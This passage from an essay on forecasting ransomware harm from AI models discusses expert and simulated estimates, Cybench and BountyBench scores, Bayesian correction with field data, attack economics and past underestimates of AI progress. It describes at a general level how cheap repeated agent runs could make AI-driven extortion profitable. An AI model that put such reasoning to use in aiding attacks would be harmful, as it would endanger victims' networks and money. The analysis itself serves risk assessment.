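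Nine human experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, and in some places the increases in total risk they estimated were more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts. The human and simulated estimates were fairly close for probabilities but differed for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

The link between test scores and harm is weak at some steps. The scores come from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Neither includes anything like a ransom negotiation, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench for that step, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well attackers could lock the files. They call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

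The estimate without AI is better supported because the researchers compared it with actual ransom payments. If every criminal earned as much as the model implies, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year worldwide. The actual total for 2024 was $813 million. A forecast can pass this check even if individual steps contain large errors, as long as the errors cancel out. Those errors would still make any prediction of what happens when AI improves one of the steps unreliable.

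The damage estimate depends on which victims the forecaster has in mind. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions ransoms of $4.4 million, $15 million and $19 million, while Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of small firms pay an average of $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Basing the estimate on famous cases would inflate it, much as the deadliest London raids inflated the Air Staff's casualty forecast.

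*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found few published estimates of this sort and warned against settling too early on simplified risk scores. Murray and colleagues have a good answer to critics who think such estimates are too speculative. Published numbers let experts see exactly which step they disagree about, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may have very different figures in mind.

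### Correcting the estimate with field data

A forecaster who has never seen the attacks in the worked example might give a 25% chance to a success rate of 0.5%, a 50% chance to 2% and a 25% chance to 6%, for a weighted average of 2.6%. Suppose investigators then follow 300 attacks and record two that did damage. The expected number of successes at the three rates would be 1.5, 6 and 18. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of seeing two successes at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

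| True success rate | Before the data | After 2 successes in 300 | The same, if victims hide half their losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 74% | 23% |
| 2% | 50% | 26% | 76% |
| 6% | 25% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Average forecast | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The data make the highest rate very unlikely, whether or not victims hide their losses. But the forecast rises from 0.9% to 1.7% if half of them do.

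Actual reporting is much less complete than that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The FBI receives mostly American complaints, so underreporting explains only part of the gap.

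Failed attacks are even harder to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms or for how many of them succeed. It cites Verizon's 2026 study of more than 31,000 security incidents, over 22,000 of which were confirmed breaches. That share, about 70%, reflects which events companies notice and report, so it isn't the attackers' success rate. Companies don't report failed password guesses, for example.

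The framework counts an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI for anything. As more criminals write their emails with a chatbot, that count will approach the total number of attacks even if AI makes no difference to the damage. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that cyber insurance claims rose by about 40% in 2024, before any model could finish a long test attack. A similar rise in 2027 would therefore also be poor evidence of harm from AI, unless losses grew fastest among the kinds of attack that AI helps most.

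### How AI differs from a weapon

Reliability and supply caused much of the gap for tanks and the Sparrow missile, but they matter far less for software. Every copy of a model is identical to the one testers measured, while American soldiers sometimes received rifles worse than the ones that had passed the trials. A copy also takes hours to make and does not need to be sent home from a carrier for nine months of repairs. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, note that most American homes did not have electric light until almost 70 years after Edison's bulb, whereas language models spread across the world quickly.

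Besides the model, attackers still need computing power, servers that nobody can trace to them and a way to collect the money. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave such limits, and the risk of arrest, as reasons why AI would not greatly increase the number of attacks per group.

An air force could not fight with a missile that missed 98% of the time, but extortionists could profit from a similar failure rate because their attempts are cheap. At a 2.2% success rate, the criminals in the worked example need about 46 attempts for each success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 46 runs at that price would cost about $7,700. Murray and colleagues' figures imply an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, counting the victims who refuse to pay.

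Repeated attempts help only if they differ. Suppose a model can always break into one network in ten and never into the others. Ten tries at the same network then do no better than one, but trying ten different networks gives a 65% chance of at least one success. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can therefore benefit from repeated attempts in a way that a spy targeting one particular ministry cannot.

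An agent that carries out the whole attack also needs no trained crew. In the biology trial, novices had to turn the models' advice into laboratory work themselves, and they mostly failed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that criminals will buy ready-made AI services that write phishing kits, adapt published exploits and guide the buyers once they are inside a network, but not that every petty criminal will become an elite hacker. It cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which judged that only highly capable groups would make full use of the best models in the near term.

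Defenders can copy software too, so a patch can reach millions of computers within a day, faster than any army could issue a countermeasure. They can also use the same models to find flaws and spot intruders. Murray and colleagues leave these responses out because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner, so their estimates are probably too high. The advantage may differ between victims, since a large bank can use AI in its defences while a dentist's office with an old server may never install the patch.

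Weapons trials usually overstated how well a weapon would perform in the field, but AI tests can understate it. An attacker with more money can run a model past the testers' cap. Testers may also count an attack that stalls after 22 of 32 steps as a failure, though a skilled person could take over at that point. Even a model that fails ten runs out of ten could have a true success rate of up to 26%. If the rate were 5% in the worked example, the 2,000 attacks would still succeed three or four times a year. A forecaster should therefore treat a capped score as a minimum and raise the upper end of the estimate.

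### What past AI forecasts imply

A weapon's design stays fixed for years, but a forecast based on this month's AI model may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, but AI experts also underestimated it.

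| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
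| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Evaluators made the same mistake. In November 2025, The Decoder reports, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI models can do was doubling every eight months. The institute later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models soon improved faster than that. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

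Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and also chose which forecasts to score. But the misses are large and nearly all in one direction, so a forecaster has good reason not to discount predictions of test scores, and perhaps to raise them. Forecasts of effects on society were more accurate, as Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now.

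Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why AI's effects might lag behind its capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society can change only as fast as people and organisations do. If AI designs a new drug in a day, for example, the clinical trials still take years. Amara's law describes a similar lag. The article announces a new research organisation founded on this view, and it states the argument more than it tests it.

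On their account, a forecaster should apply a large discount wherever harm depends on an organisation changing how it works. A ministry that wanted to use AI persuasion, for example, would have to find staff, money and an audience. Ransomware fits this argument less well, because a ten-person gang can change its methods in a week while its victims take months to install an update, so slow institutions make the harm larger. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. Breaking into a network is easy to check, because the attacker can see whether they have the files.

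In the worked example, Todd's record is a reason to assume that within a year the model will take over the test network every time, which raises the loss from $35 million to $58 million. The argument about institutions affects the number of attacks. If criminals took up the new tools so quickly that attacks doubled, the loss would be $115 million, but if they were as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations in general to be, it would stay near $58 million. That twofold difference is smaller than the twelvefold range left by the guesses about the other steps. A test in which the model had to break in from outside and evade a live security team would narrow that range.
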